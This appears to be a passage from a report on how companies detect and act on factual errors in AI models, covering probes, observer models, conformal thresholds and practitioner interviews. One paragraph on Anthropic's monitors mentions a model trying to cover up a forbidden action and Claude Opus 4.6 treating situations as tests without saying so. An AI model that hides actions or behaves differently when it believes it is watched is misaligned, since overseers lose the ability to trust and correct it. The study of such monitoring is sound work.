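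Using a second model helps detect repeated errors. When Tan and colleagues combined the original model's internal activity with a second model's, the AUROC on one model's self-consistent science errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated an error. This is compatible with the earlier finding that models often choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, because the 9.6% is a share of all the questions where Qwen repeated an error, including those that Llama answered correctly.

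*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) describes a detector that reads several layers at once and needs so much memory that it can only check answers after the model has produced them. The paper's main comparison uses only 57 tokens, so it is early evidence at best.

### Monitors at Anthropic

Companies that build their own models don't face the access problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic runs production monitors that use tools to translate a model's internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

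Anthropic published a tool of this type in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

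Anthropic is mainly concerned here with misaligned behaviour, such as a model trying to cover up a forbidden action, rather than errors like a wrong refund deadline. The monitors show that a company can read a model's internal activity in a live system, but they are weak evidence that anyone uses this activity to find ordinary factual errors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

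### Declining to answer at a chosen error rate

Companies can also use the confidence thresholds they rely on for routing to decide when a system should decline a question. Statisticians have developed what are called conformal methods for choosing the threshold so that errors stay below a chosen rate.

Suppose the support team wants at most 1% of questions to get a wrong answer, instead of the current 2%. Staff label 999 past answers as right or wrong, about 20 of which are wrong. The team then raises the threshold until the following condition holds:

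(wrong answers above the threshold + 1) / (999 + 1) ≤ 0.01

The condition allows at most 9 of the wrong answers to stay above the threshold. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the next question, whose answer nobody has checked. If that question comes from the same mix as the labelled ones, its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most 1%, averaged over the samples the team might have labelled.

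The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is useless. If the assistant declined half of all questions at random, about 1% of all questions would get a wrong answer, but 2% of the customers who got an answer would still get a wrong one. A good score lets the assistant decline mostly questions it would have got wrong.

To make a promise about the answers customers receive, the team needs a separate calculation. For instance, it could fix a threshold and then label a fresh sample. If 600 answers are above the threshold and 6 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 1%, and the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 2%. If the team tried many thresholds on the same sample and reported the best, that claim would be too optimistic.

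Both calculations assume that future questions and answers will resemble the labelled ones. A new returns policy, a holiday rush or an update to the model can break this assumption without any change in the confidence scores. A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate on one topic. If 5% of answers concern warranties and a fifth of those are wrong, the warranty errors add only 1 percentage point to the overall rate.

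Obeso and colleagues tested a simpler threshold, with no guaranteed error rate, on a set of hard factual questions. It stopped the model whenever a probe's score was too high. Without the threshold, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With it, the remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. At that rate, the support assistant would send staff about 4,900 questions a day that it would have answered correctly. The real number would probably be lower, because the assistant's questions are much easier and it has documents to answer from.

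### Do the usual explanations hold up?

Few companies use probes on their own model's activity because closed models don't give them access to it. Companies also seldom report using semantic entropy or an observer, but lack of access doesn't explain this, since both methods need only text.

Cost explains less of the lag than one might expect, at least for the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. They described running costs as negligible compared with paying experts such as doctors or senior engineers. An agent that saves a doctor an hour could generate ten extra answers and still be cheap. Cost matters more for a busy support assistant, and one team had trained its own open model because rented models were too expensive at its volume of work.

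Some methods for catching errors are too slow for live products but fast enough for other products. Repeated sampling takes seconds, which is a problem for a voice assistant but not for an agent that prepares insurance paperwork overnight. Only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed immediate responses. The other 15 had agents that could work in the background, some of them in hourly or overnight batches.

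A shortage of labelled data is a more convincing explanation. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes on 15,090 answers that people had labelled. At two minutes per answer, that labelling would take about 500 hours. A company can't easily reuse labels from other data either. Probes trained on a much larger set of general questions, without source documents, had an AUROC 0.16 to 0.24 lower, though other differences in the set-up explain part of that gap.

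Obeso and colleagues got good results from about 2,000 answers per model, which a model with web search had labelled. But a web search can't confirm whether a customer's parcel has arrived or what an internal policy allows, so many companies would still need staff to label answers. Van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees said that experts were expensive to recruit and that internal testers found the work boring.

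*HalluScan* (2026) points out that repeated sampling needs no additional training data. A company still needs some labelled answers to choose a threshold and measure how many errors the method misses, but a few hundred may be enough to start.

Maintenance may matter as much as labels. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that they kept running an old model alongside its replacement because their prompts and tests were so closely fitted to the old one. Teams also avoided training models themselves because they would have to repeat the work after each upgrade. A probe attached to a particular model would also need retraining after an upgrade. An observer avoids most of this work, since Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that leaving a model's answers out of the training data lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02.

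### When a score doesn't show what to fix

Even a company with a good detector may not know what to do with the results. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, and 17 of their 19 interviewees described it. One participant's team measured how well its answers matched their sources but had not decided what to do if the score was 0.5. When she asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

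A low score is hard to act on because several parts of the system can cause the same error. Suppose the shoe shop's assistant gives the wrong returns deadline. The search may have found an old page, the prompt may tell the assistant to be so brief that it drops an exception, or the model may have misread the right page. An engineer can check the search first by putting the correct page into the prompt by hand. If that fixes the answer, the search was probably at fault. Otherwise, she can keep the same page in the prompt and change the instructions, then the model.

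Semantic entropy doesn't remove the need for this work. According to *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), a high score shows that the model is uncertain, but not why.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. This is sensible, but as with a gradual release, reviewers may have to read many answers. They would need about 2,300 from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%. Re-running 50 questions that the assistant previously got wrong is much quicker, but the team also needs to check that the change hasn't spoiled answers that were right. The researchers also suggest writing down, before building each part, how it is most likely to fail, how the team would notice and what the team could change.

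Sometimes the team knows about a problem and releases the product anyway. One participant said that evaluation results arrived late in development and colleagues decided to launch and deal with the problems later, a decision that a better detector wouldn't have changed.

The gap explains why teams get little from measuring errors, but not why they don't use more tools to block them. A guardrail can stop a wrong answer, or send it to a person, even if no one knows whether the search or the prompt caused the error. False alarms are probably a bigger obstacle to using guardrails.

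### The case that research lags behind practice

Many practitioners would say that research lags behind practice. None of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed reported using large standard benchmarks to evaluate a live product, and one called such tests "bordering on useless" for his purposes. A model's score on exam questions is a poor predictor of whether it will follow a particular shop's returns policy. Another participant complained that the available evaluation frameworks were academic and untested in products.

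Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal "vibe checks" are a necessary adaptation to language models, not a sign of poor practice. Companies use general-purpose models for specific jobs, often without an agreed right answer, and familiar metrics don't show what to change. People testing a model can notice problems that no metric was set up to measure. In one case, a young Black woman found a chatbot patronising, a problem the team had missed.

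The argument is strongest for tone, humour or usefulness, on which reasonable users disagree. It is much weaker for a returns deadline, because the policy determines the right answer and a person's general impression of a fluent reply is a poor way to check it. Some participants in van der Maden and colleagues' study also described teams that launched products without evaluating them at all, which is hard to see as an adaptation.

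Practitioners also have good reason to doubt that published detection scores apply to their products. All six models whose answers Rathmayr and colleagues tested date from 2023, whereas half of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed reported using the newest Anthropic or OpenAI models at the time. Researchers mostly score written answers, while companies increasingly need to know whether an agent changed the right record. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of detection methods, concludes that no single approach is sufficient and that many uncertainty-based methods flag too much. A company that waits for better evidence before adding one of these detectors may simply be cautious, but that doesn't excuse it from labelling a sample of its own answers, which it would need in order to test any detector.
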